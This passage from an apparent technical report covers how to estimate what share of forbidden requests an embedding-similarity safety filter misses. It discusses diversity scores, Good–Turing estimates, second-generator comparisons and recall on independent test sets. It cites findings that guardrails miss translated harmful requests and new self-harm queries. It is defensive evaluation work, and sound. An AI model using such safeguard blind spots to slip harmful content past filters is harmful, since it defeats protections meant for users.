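Stronger steering made the violations clearer, but it reduced the variety of examples in seven of eight combinations of model and concept. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings that expressed the violation most strongly tended to produce worse detectors, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57. The team therefore recommends choosing a setting by a combined score for success, coherence and diversity. The evidence for including diversity is modest. For sycophancy, adding it changed the score's correlation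 with the detector's AUC from 0.38 to between 0.35 and 0.43. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.10 to 0.27 for the combined scores.

The loss of variety should matter at least as much to a similarity filter, because near-copies add almost no coverage. The gains over prompting are less likely to transfer, because the study generated steered answers to existing prompts, not forbidden requests, and those prompts supplied much of the variety. The method also needs 128 violating texts to find the direction and another 100 for tuning, all of which an operator could store directly as exemplars.

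### Wrong labels near the boundary

A method that generates less typical examples also produces more texts that don't belong to the forbidden class, and the false refusals they cause add up in a similarity filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated exemplars are permitted texts, and each makes the filter refuse a different 0.1% of permitted inputs. Together they cause a false-positive rate of 5%. A check that removes 40 of them reduces this to 1%. If the check also discards a tenth of the 950 correct exemplars, the filter loses 95, some of which may have been the only ones covering an unusual kind of request.

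Mazza and Levi measured how much checking matters for borderline cases. In their system, one model always defends the intended label while two others judge it. The software keeps an example only if both judges accept the label within two rounds, and otherwise has the generator revise it to address their objections. On human-made test data, a classifier trained on the checked examples was 85% accurate. Accuracy was 58% without checking or revision, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own work. Skipping the checks would probably reduce accuracy less for a generator that writes plain examples, because Mazza and Levi deliberately asked for cases near the boundary.

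One disputed answer explained the role of a vaccine adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. A judge first labeled the answer health advice, then reversed that label. If a similarity filter stored the answer as a violation, it could block ordinary questions about vaccines.

Discarding disputed examples is simpler but leaves the boundary thinly covered. For *ExpGuard* (2026), three language models assigned each text to one of 13 categories of harm or to a harmless category, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous texts, which were 4.8% of those generated on specialised subjects. Models can also agree on a wrong label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges that when one model writes and checks all the data, accuracy measures only agreement with that model. Even two classifiers trained on the same full dataset disagreed on 9.5% of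 held-out cases.

### Keeping exemplars out of permitted content

An example can also drift from the forbidden subject when a model rewrites it. Sharma and colleagues had a model write additional attacks for their training data and found that many no longer obtained an answer to the original forbidden question. Training on these loosely related texts made the classifiers worse. They then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question. In a later system, they left this data out because the harmless examples that came with it were too similar to the forbidden categories and added noise.

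The constitution's permitted categories helped limit false refusals. A prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to the Claude chatbot. After the team expanded these categories, adjusted the thresholds and made other improvements, a new version aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Examples from the permitted categories also improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had a general pool of harmless text. The examples apparently made the two classes easier to separate, so the classifiers could catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

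The remaining false refusals clustered near the forbidden subject. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of users' chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. An average over all traffic can therefore hide a high false-positive rate for people who work in a sensitive field.

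*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a training set that emphasizes permitted text even more. Of its 1.26 million generated prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden category, and 17% are ordinary. A plain similarity filter doesn't use the last two groups when it scores an input, but its operator can use them to screen new exemplars. If an exemplar's similarity to a permitted example is at or above the threshold, the filter will refuse that permitted example. The operator can then drop the exemplar, in which case the filter will miss any forbidden requests that only that exemplar would have caught, or keep it and add a rule that also compares inputs with permitted examples.

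## What can the example set itself reveal about the gap?

Before launch, an operator may have thousands of generated examples but no real forbidden inputs to test them against. The operator can still calculate how varied the examples are, estimate how often the generator would produce something new, compare the set with another generator's output, and count the examples in each policy category. Each of these checks can reveal some kinds of gap, but none measures how much of the real forbidden content the examples cover.

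### Diversity scores

The simplest diversity score is the mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of exemplars. A lower value means a more diverse set, but the value hardly changes once a set is fairly varied. Suppose the exemplars form groups of equal size, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. Going from 2 groups to 4 lowers the mean from about 0.5 to 0.25, but going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from about 0.05 to 0.025.

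Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles in both cases. For n exemplars, let K be the n × n table of their similarities. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n add up to 1 and show how evenly the set's variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The result is an effective number of different exemplars. It is 1 if all exemplars are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of 0.

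For DCScore, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treat each exemplar as a class of its own. They calculate how confidently a classifier based on similarity would assign each exemplar to itself, then add up the probabilities:

DCScore = Σᵢ [ exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Four exemplars with nothing in common score 4.0 if τ is 0.1 but only 1.9 if τ is 1, so two DCScores are comparable only if they use the same τ.

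Zhu and colleagues present DCScore as needing less computation than the Vendi Score, but this advantage may not apply to a large similarity filter. They calculate that, when similarity is a dot product, computation grows with d²n for the Vendi Score and n²d for DCScore, where n is the number of exemplars and d is the length of an embedding. With 10,000 exemplars and embeddings of length 1,536, n²d is 6.5 times d²n.

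### A diverse set with a missing subtopic

Suppose a policy forbids five unrelated subtopics that are equally common in real use. Exemplars on different subtopics have a similarity of 0, and a real request has a similarity of 0.7 to every exemplar on its own subtopic. The filter's threshold is 0.6, so one exemplar is enough to cover a subtopic.

Sets A and B each have 20 exemplars. Set A has five on each of four subtopics, with a similarity of 0.7 within a subtopic. Set B has four on each of the five subtopics, but they are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95.

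| Measure | Set A, four subtopics | Set B, five subtopics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Vendi Score | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |

Set A is more diverse than set B by all three scores, although it misses a fifth of the forbidden inputs and set B misses none. For unrelated groups of equal size, the Vendi Score is the number of groups times the score within one group. That is 4 × 2.42 for set A and 5 × 1.22 for set B, so the varied wording within set A's four subtopics raises its score by more than the missing fifth subtopic lowers it. Similarly, Friedman and Dieng found that some image generators reproduced every class in a labeled dataset but were still less diverse than the dataset.

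Adding examples to a set can also lower its diversity without changing its coverage. If an operator starts with four unrelated exemplars and adds 96 copies of one of them, the Vendi Score drops from 4 to 1.2, but the covered region stays the same.

Choosing a better score doesn't solve the problem. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on datasets of 10,000 items. In each series of five datasets, they varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were, and kept the other two properties fixed. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly.

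No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so an operator who sees a score rise can't tell whether the set has gained new subtopics or just a more even spread. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that Su and colleagues advise against using it, though its results varied with the embedding model.

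The number of categories matters most for a similarity filter. To measure it, the researchers recommend either the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. Set A also scores better on both. The researchers' experiment kept the other properties fixed, whereas sets A and B differ in both wording and subtopics, as two real exemplar sets would.

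All of these scores describe a set without comparing it to anything else. Friedman and Dieng count this as a strength because their score can be used where no reference data exist. But without a reference, a score can't show that a subtopic is missing. Diversity scores are more useful for finding repetition, such as checking whether a new prompt produces more near-copies than the old one.

### What the generator has yet to write

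A different approach is to estimate how much new content the generator would produce if it kept going. The operator first sorts the exemplars into kinds, such as subtopics. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw is of a kind not yet in the set. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the share of exemplars whose kind occurs exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (kinds that occur once) / N

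Here N is the number of exemplars. If 300 of 10,000 exemplars are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 3%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one exemplar at random. There is a 3% chance that it was the only one of its kind, in which case its kind is absent from the remaining 9,999. The generator produced it the same way it will produce the next exemplar, so the next one should also be of a new kind about 3% of the time.

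Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same estimate to study factual errors, and they give a margin of error derived from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / N )

With 10,000 exemplars and γ = 0.05, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the missing mass could be anywhere from 0% to 8.1%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 exemplars. But the formula has to hold for every possible generator, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

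The estimate also assumes that the draws are independent. A generator that writes 20 examples in one reply avoids repeating itself within that reply, which can make rare kinds look more numerous than they are. The operator must calculate the estimate before removing duplicates. If only one example of each kind is left, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%, however complete the set is.

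### What counts as a new kind

The estimated missing mass depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the exemplars into kinds. For example, an operator might have four exemplars about fraud: a fake charity that phones people, one that emails them, and two fake invoices sent by email. If the operator groups them by scheme, each kind occurs twice and the estimate is 0%. If the operator groups them by scheme and channel, the two charity exemplars are different kinds that each occur once, and the estimate is 50%.

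Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* when they collected short instructions that might improve a model's performance on a task. When two instructions had to share at least half of their words to count as the same kind, nearly every instruction was the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed close to 100%, which made the supply look endless.

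When items had to share only a quarter of their words to be grouped together, the same data suggested a limited supply, with an estimated total of about 191 kinds for one benchmark and 550 for another. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply seems to run out depends on how items are grouped, not on the task. Grouping by shared words also tends to exaggerate novelty, because it counts paraphrases as different.

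The estimates were also unstable. The model had written its instructions in batches, so they were not independent draws. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 kinds, but it ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which batch was left out.

A similarity filter's own threshold can define new kinds, by counting an exemplar as new if its similarity to every other exemplar is below the threshold. The share of such exemplars estimates how much of the generator's next output the filter would miss, and the operator doesn't have to sort the exemplars into groups. The margin of error above doesn't apply here because it requires fixed kinds. Similarity doesn't produce them, since one exemplar can be close to two others that are far from each other.

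*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a bound that does work with a rule of this type. It is an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's next failure will be unlike any found so far. In one test, a failure counted as new if the embedding of its description was not similar enough to those of earlier failures, and the bound remained valid. The bound holds at every point during sampling, so a tester can check it after each batch and stop once it is low enough. An operator could try the same method on generated exemplars, with each exemplar taking the place of a failure.

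### Predicting further draws

The missing mass describes only the next draw. An operator deciding whether to pay for another 10,000 exemplars wants to know how many new kinds they would add. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use smoothed Good–Turing estimation for such predictions. Let n₁ be the number of kinds that occur once, n₂ the number that occur twice, and so on. The predicted number of new kinds in t times as many further draws is

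new kinds = Σₛ hₛ nₛ, for s from 1 to k

hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P( Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s )

The last factor is the probability of at least s successes in k attempts, each with a success rate of 1/(t+1). For example, let 10,000 exemplars contain 300 kinds that occur once, 100 that occur twice, and 50, 30, 20 and 15 that occur three to six times. With k = 6 and t = 1, the formula gives

0.98 × 300 − 0.89 × 100 + 0.66 × 50 − 0.34 × 30 + 0.11 × 20 − 0.02 × 15 ≈ 231

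Another 10,000 draws should therefore add about 231 kinds. That is fewer than the 300 the initial rate of 3% would give, because the rate falls as fewer of the generator's rarer kinds remain unseen.

The probability factor smooths the prediction. For three times as many further draws, it reduces the multiplier on n₆ from 729 to 0.18. Without it, one kind more or less in n₆ could change the result by hundreds.

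Li and colleagues tested the method by asking language models to name mathematical theorems. They used between a quarter and a half of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain, and the predictions were close. The estimates can also change which generator looks better. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. Similarly, an operator might get more new kinds by continuing with the generator that has produced fewer so far.

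Predictions much further ahead are less reliable. In their main results, the researchers extrapolated to 100 times as many draws, well beyond the range they had tested. For open-ended questions, where they grouped answers by embedding distance, most models seemed to have shown about 23% of what they could produce. This share hardly changed when they made the groups finer or coarser, which seems to contradict the results on prompt instructions.

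Some of that stability may come from the formula. If every answer were of a different kind, the formula with k = 6 would give a total of 6.8 times the number seen, whether the model could produce thousands of kinds or millions. An operator can use the method to decide whether to double or triple an exemplar set, but it is a poor guide to how many kinds a generator could produce in all.

### Content the generator never writes

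These estimates cover only what this generator would still write, which is their main limit. Suppose the generator behind set A never writes about the fifth subtopic. After 10,000 draws, each of the other four has probably come up many times. Because no subtopic has then appeared exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 0%, even though the filter misses a fifth of real forbidden inputs. The estimate would also be 0% for a generator that repeated the same sentence 10,000 times.

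Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, deal with the same problem in question answering. They query a language model repeatedly and estimate the chance that the correct answer is not yet among its replies. Each further query lowers this chance by less than the one before. Their theory starts from an ideal model that gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct. For real models, they drop this assumption. They add an "everything else" option to the candidate answers and calibrate on questions with known answers, so that their guarantees hold for the true answers. An operator without real forbidden inputs cannot calibrate in a comparable way.

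A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If 30% of the next draws would be new, the set is incomplete, and more draws from the same generator will add to it. An estimate near zero means that this generator would produce few new examples, either because the set is complete or because the generator's range is narrow.

### Comparing two generators

A second generator can reveal some of what the first one leaves out. The procedure proposed here is not an established test. The operator prompts a different model, preferably with different instructions, to write examples of forbidden content without access to the existing exemplars. After removing texts the policy permits, the operator scores the rest with the filter and counts how many fall below the threshold.

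Suppose the filter misses 110 of 500 texts from the second generator, or 22%. At 95% confidence, the miss rate for that generator's whole output is between 18% and 26%. The operator should also run new texts from the original generator through the filter. If it misses 5% of those, most of the 22% comes from differences between the generators, not from drawing too few exemplars.

The texts need checking because the filter should pass permitted ones. If 30 of the 110 texts it passed are permitted and the 390 it blocked are all forbidden, the filter has missed 80 of 470 forbidden texts, or 17%. The operator can then read those 80 to see whether they contain new subtopics or only new wordings, and add the useful ones to the exemplar set. After that, measuring the gap again requires new texts.

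The result would equal the true coverage gap if the second generator's output resembled real forbidden inputs. A weaker condition can also be enough. Suppose real forbidden inputs consist of 100 equally common kinds. Each generator writes 70 of them, equally often, and the filter catches a kind only if the original generator writes it. The true gap is 30%. The measured gap depends on how many kinds the two generators have in common:

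| Kinds that both generators write | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43% | 30% |
| 49 | 30% | 30% |
| 60 | 14% | 30% |
| 70 | 0% | 30% |

Chance would produce an overlap of 49 kinds, since 70% of 70 is 49, and the measured gap would then be correct. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the generators omit many of the same kinds, the overlap is larger and the measured gap is too small. In the last row, both generators write the same 70 kinds, so the measured gap is zero.

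Language models probably share blind spots, because they are trained on similar text in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that answers from different models to the same question had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. But Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of this similarity to the shared prompt, so the figures overstate how much the models' ideas overlap.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, which an operator could use to choose a second generator. The measure combines the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random pairs of answers:

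N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

If N is 1, answers from two different models differ no more than answers from the same model. If N is 0, the two models' answers are as far apart as random pairs. With distances of 0.8 for random pairs, 0.4 between models and 0.3 within a model, N is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8. Answering the same prompt makes texts more alike both within and between models, so it doesn't make two models look more similar than they are. Other things being equal, a second generator with a low N is the better choice. But N describes typical answers, and two models with a low N can still omit the same rare subtopics.

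Switching models can greatly change the estimated total. In the study of prompt instructions, Spangher and colleagues replaced a small model with a leading one, and the estimate for the same task rose from 337 kinds to 1,061. Both estimates are rough, but the first gave no indication that the second would be so much higher.

A large measured gap is therefore a clear reason to extend the exemplar set, while a small one may only mean that the generators are alike. Adding a third or fourth generator helps if it differs from the others, but only tests on inputs that didn't come from a generator can show what they all miss.

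### Counting by policy category

If people wrote the policy, it is another source of information from outside the generator. An operator can list the policy's categories and subtopics, assign each exemplar to one of them, and look for empty entries. This can reveal a subtopic that the generator never produces, which the diversity scores and the Good–Turing estimate can't detect. In the earlier example, a list of the five subtopics would show that set A has nothing on the fifth.

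Operators often want to reduce such a table to one number, and the result then depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose a policy has four categories with 50 subtopics in total:

| Category | Subtopics listed | Subtopics with an exemplar | Share filled | Expected share of forbidden inputs | Weight by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 | 18 | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Harassment | 10 | 8 | 80% | 25% | 10% |
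| Privacy | 10 | 7 | 70% | 13% | 10% |
| Weapons | 10 | 3 | 30% | 2% | 70% |

The same exemplars give different coverage figures depending on the weighting. Coverage is 72% (36 out of 50) when every subtopic counts equally and 67.5% when every category counts equally. Weighting by the expected share of forbidden inputs raises it to 84%, because fraud makes up the largest share of those inputs, while weighting by harm lowers it to 45%.

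Weighting each category by its expected share of inputs comes closest to the definition of coverage, in which common inputs count for more, but before launch those shares are guesses. Weighting by harm instead accounts for how much damage the missed inputs could do. A single total can hide the 30% for weapons, so an operator should report the categories separately and choose any weights before seeing the counts.

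The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how the categories are weighted. If an operator orders 5,000 examples in each of two categories, and the estimated missing mass is 1% in one and 5% in the other, the combined estimate is 3%. That figure depends on the quotas the operator set for the generator. If nine in ten real forbidden inputs belong to the second category, weighting by use gives 4.6%.

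A filter can miss unsafe questions on a subtopic even when it has an exemplar for that subtopic. Retrieval Augmented Rejection had a decoy document for each of its 98 subtopics, so a count would have shown 100% coverage, but the filter missed 11% of the unsafe questions on those subtopics. The operator can make the count stricter by requiring exemplars in several languages or forms for each subtopic. But with 50 subtopics, four languages and three forms, the table has 600 entries, and many of the empty ones will be combinations that real users rarely send.

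The list can also be incomplete. Exemplars that fit none of its entries are a useful warning that the policy's writers may have missed a subtopic. If the generator also wrote the list, the list and the exemplars probably omit many of the same subtopics, so a table without empty entries is much weaker evidence of good coverage.

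## How can the gap be measured with independent test data?

To estimate the coverage gap, an operator needs forbidden inputs that the generator did not write. The operator defines which inputs count as forbidden, collects a sample of them from an independent source, removes near-copies of exemplars, sets the threshold according to an allowed false-positive rate, and reports recall for each category. For most of these steps, taking a shortcut makes the filter look better than it is.

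### Defining the population

Coverage refers to the forbidden inputs a filter would receive in use, so the operator has to specify the policy, product, languages and time period. The operator also has to decide whether to count conversations or messages. If a conversation contains ten forbidden messages and the filter refuses one, recall is 100% by conversation and 10% by message.

Published safety results often leave unclear what their rates count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

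### Collecting an independent sample

Live traffic is the most representative test data, but forbidden inputs are rare in it, and the ones the filter misses are scattered among all the inputs it passed. Suppose a filter refuses 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, and reviewers confirm that 400 of those are forbidden. They then read a random 2,000 of the 99,000 passed inputs and find 2 forbidden ones. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 99 forbidden inputs in total, for coverage of about 80%. But because the reviewers found only two, the 95% confidence interval for total misses runs from 12 to about 360, which puts coverage between 53% and 97%.

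An operator can find more forbidden inputs in past incidents and in public collections of human-written requests, or can ask people to write forbidden requests based on the policy without seeing the exemplars. These samples match the population less closely than live traffic does, but they are less likely to miss the same kinds of requests that the generator misses.

The test data has to come from a new source, because new inputs from the same source aren't enough to measure the gap. Fomin measured the difference with his linear classifier, using 18 datasets. Its AUC was 0.997 on unseen prompts from the datasets it was trained on, and 0.912 when he withheld each dataset from training and tested on it. For six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the classifier had not been trained on any data from that dataset.

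One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A second classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. A similarity filter doesn't learn such cues, but it can still benefit from them. In Fomin's data, the average similarity between text embeddings was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets, so test inputs from the same dataset as the exemplars are, on average, closer to them.

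Newly written prompts are another check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guardrail model scored 6.5 to 57.2 points lower on 145 new prompts than on public benchmark prompts.

### Removing near-copies

A test input that copies an exemplar scores close to 1, so the filter catches it at any reasonable threshold. The test set can contain copies even when it and the exemplars come from differently named collections, because public collections reuse one another's prompts. If a filter catches 470 of 500 test inputs and 100 of those are near-copies, removing them lowers recall from 94% to 92.5% (370 of 400). If 400 are near-copies, removing them lowers recall to 70% (70 of 100).

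The operator can identify copies by long runs of identical words or by a similarity far above the filter's threshold, such as 0.95. Using the threshold itself would remove every input the filter catches and leave recall at zero. Even with the stricter criteria, the filter catches all the removed inputs, so measured recall may be too low if people often paste known forbidden texts. Reporting recall before and after removal shows how much the copies affect it.

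### Setting the threshold

The operator should set the threshold using permitted inputs, before anyone looks at how the forbidden test inputs score. Suppose the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1% and has 999 permitted inputs from live traffic. Placing the threshold just above the tenth-highest score keeps the expected rate at 1% or less, by the same counting argument as for held-out exemplars. In 95% of such calibrations, the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With only 99 permitted inputs and the threshold just above the highest score, the range is 0.03% to 3.7%.

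Live traffic also contains some forbidden inputs, which tend to score high and would push the threshold up, so someone should read the highest-scoring inputs and remove the forbidden ones. Permitted inputs from elsewhere are a poor substitute for live traffic, because the codebook that Alanova and colleagues tested needed very different thresholds on different permitted sets.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall, as Ganguly and colleagues define it, is useful for comparing detectors. But fixing recall makes the threshold depend on the forbidden test inputs, so the same test can't also provide an independent estimate of recall.

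### Recall by category and its uncertainty

A test on a limited number of inputs gives an estimate, which needs a margin of error. For an observed recall p on n independent inputs, the Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a filter catches 470 of 500 inputs, recall is 94%, with an interval from 91.6% to 95.8%. The uncertainty is larger for individual categories, especially small ones. The same 470 could break down as follows:

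| Category | Test inputs | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 300 | 295 | 98.3% | 96.2% to 99.3% |
| Harassment | 150 | 146 | 97.3% | 93.3% to 99.0% |
| Weapons | 50 | 29 | 58.0% | 44.2% to 70.6% |
| All | 500 | 470 | 94.0% | 91.6% to 95.8% |

The interval around the overall figure of 94% does not show that the filter misses about four in ten requests about weapons. A larger test set with the same proportion of each category would narrow the interval without changing that miss rate.

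Overall recall depends on the mix of categories in the test set. A filter that catches 98% of one category and 10% of another has an overall recall of 89.2% if 90% of the inputs belong to the first category. With equal shares, the same filter's overall recall is 54%. Test sets usually contain whatever mix was convenient to collect, so overall recall is meaningful only if each category is weighted by its share of real use. People who search for gaps find them more often than average recall suggests.

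Differences this large occur in practice. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* scored 21.56 out of 100 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a new category drawn from real traffic, and 98.98 after updates.

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still miss some forbidden inputs. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 inputs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 inputs without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a miss, and an operator who wants that assurance for every category needs about 3,000 in each.

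These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. Test writers often produce families of similar prompts from one template, and a filter tends to catch or miss a whole family together. Kaur recommends the standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of inputs = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Here m is the average family size and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. For 500 inputs in families of ten with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 263, which widens the interval around 94% to about 90.4% to 96.3%. Kaur notes that using the effective number this way is an approximation, and recommends modeling the families statistically when their effect is large.

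### Nearest-neighbour coverage

Recall depends on the threshold. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to compare generated examples with real ones without choosing a threshold. The paper calls this measure coverage, but it is different from the coverage of a filter, so "nearest-neighbour coverage" is a clearer name here.

Let x₁ to x_N be the embeddings of N real forbidden inputs, and y₁ to y_M those of M exemplars. For each real input, let rᵢ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real inputs. Then

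nearest-neighbour coverage = share of real inputs xᵢ with at least one exemplar yⱼ such that ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ rᵢ

A filter's recall has the same form, except that every real input gets the same radius, √(2(1 − threshold)). The adaptive radius rᵢ, by contrast, is smaller where real inputs are denser.

The two measures can disagree in either direction. In the two-dimensional example, take five real forbidden inputs at 0°, 2°, 4°, 100° and 160°, with exemplars at 10° and 120°. With k = 1 and a threshold of 0.9, which covers 26° on either side of an exemplar, the results are:

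| Real input | Nearest other real input | Nearest exemplar | Counts toward nearest-neighbour coverage | Refused by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2° away | 10° away | no | yes |
| 2° | 2° away | 8° away | no | yes |
| 4° | 2° away | 6° away | no | yes |
| 100° | 60° away | 20° away | yes | yes |
| 160° | 60° away | 40° away | yes | no |

Nearest-neighbour coverage is 40%, while recall is 80%. The filter refuses the three inputs in the dense group even though the exemplar at 10° is far from them compared with the distances within the group. It misses the isolated input at 160°, although an exemplar is closer to that input than any other real input is.

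Nearest-neighbour coverage is therefore a poor estimate of how much a filter catches. It is better suited to checking whether a generator's output is distributed like real inputs, because Naeem and colleagues worked out what value to expect if the two were identical. Rank all other real inputs and all exemplars by their distance from one real input. That input is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. If both kinds come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so the expected value is

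1 − [ (N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k) ] / [ (M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k) ]

With equal numbers of real inputs and exemplars, this is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or about 97% for k = 5, which Naeem and colleagues use. With 500 real inputs but only 100 exemplars, it is about 60%. Measuring 60% in that case is no evidence that the generator leaves anything out, but measuring 60% with 500 exemplars would clearly indicate a mismatch.

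In tests on artificial data with ten groups, nearest-neighbour coverage dropped gradually as Naeem and colleagues removed nine of the groups from the generated set, one at a time or all together. But in *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) found that it failed many other simple checks, including one where a single broad group of generated data was spread over two groups of real data. None of the 12 measures they tested was suitable for judging a generator's quality in absolute terms, and all were sensitive to dataset size. An operator can still use nearest-neighbour coverage to compare two generators on the same real inputs, with the same number of exemplars from each generator.

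*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) raises a different objection, that a few generated examples can cover a dense region, so adding more there may not change the score. This is a flaw if the goal is to imitate a distribution, but it matters less for a similarity filter, where one close example is enough.

### Do public test sets resemble real use?

Recall is a good estimate of coverage only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which a system fails on every input of one kind. That kind makes up nearly all of real use but hardly appears in the test, so the system still passes.

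Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, it was 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as high.

This gap is less alarming than it looks because most of the real queries are ordinary requests, and harmful prompts should differ from those. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real hostile traffic, and that they could be close to it. Researchers would need a large public collection of real hostile requests to measure that distance, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

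By two measures of the distance between whole datasets, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as they were from the ordinary queries. A filter's recall on one may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on the other, even though both consist of harmful prompts.

The people who write a test also influence what it contains. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that testers can search a list of harms more and more thoroughly without noticing that the list is incomplete. Medicine has had the same problem with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. Decades after their introduction, a study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

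To look for such a gap in AI safety tests, Gaikwad gave the model Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A safety classifier flagged none of the 75 responses to the English requests as unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 responses to the translations (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language.

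The experiment is small, so even though it found no unsafe responses in English, the true rate could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. The 375 other responses came from the same 75 requests, so they carry less information than responses to 375 separate requests would. No native speakers checked the translations or the classifier's labels. The experiment also tested a model's own refusals instead of a filter, though API7's results show that a similarity filter can have the same weakness. Gaikwad recommends that benchmark publishers state which languages, legal systems and settings their benchmark represents. An operator's test report could do the same, so that readers don't mistake recall on English requests for recall on all requests.

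### Hard test cases and their labels

When few real inputs are available, researchers increasingly generate test cases that are meant to be difficult. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, describe a method that uses a fine-tuned language model to divide a policy into three levels of topics. It then searches for published sources on those topics and generates queries for particular countries, occupations and groups of users. The researchers tested three guard models, which they don't name, on queries about self-harm. These are the shares that each guard classified as safe:

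| Guard model | Human-written | Generated from a simple prompt | Generated with NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

Testing a guard only with simple generated queries can greatly overstate how much it catches. Guard C caught 98% of the simple generated queries about self-harm but only 60% of the human-written ones. For guards A and B, the results on the two kinds of queries were much closer.

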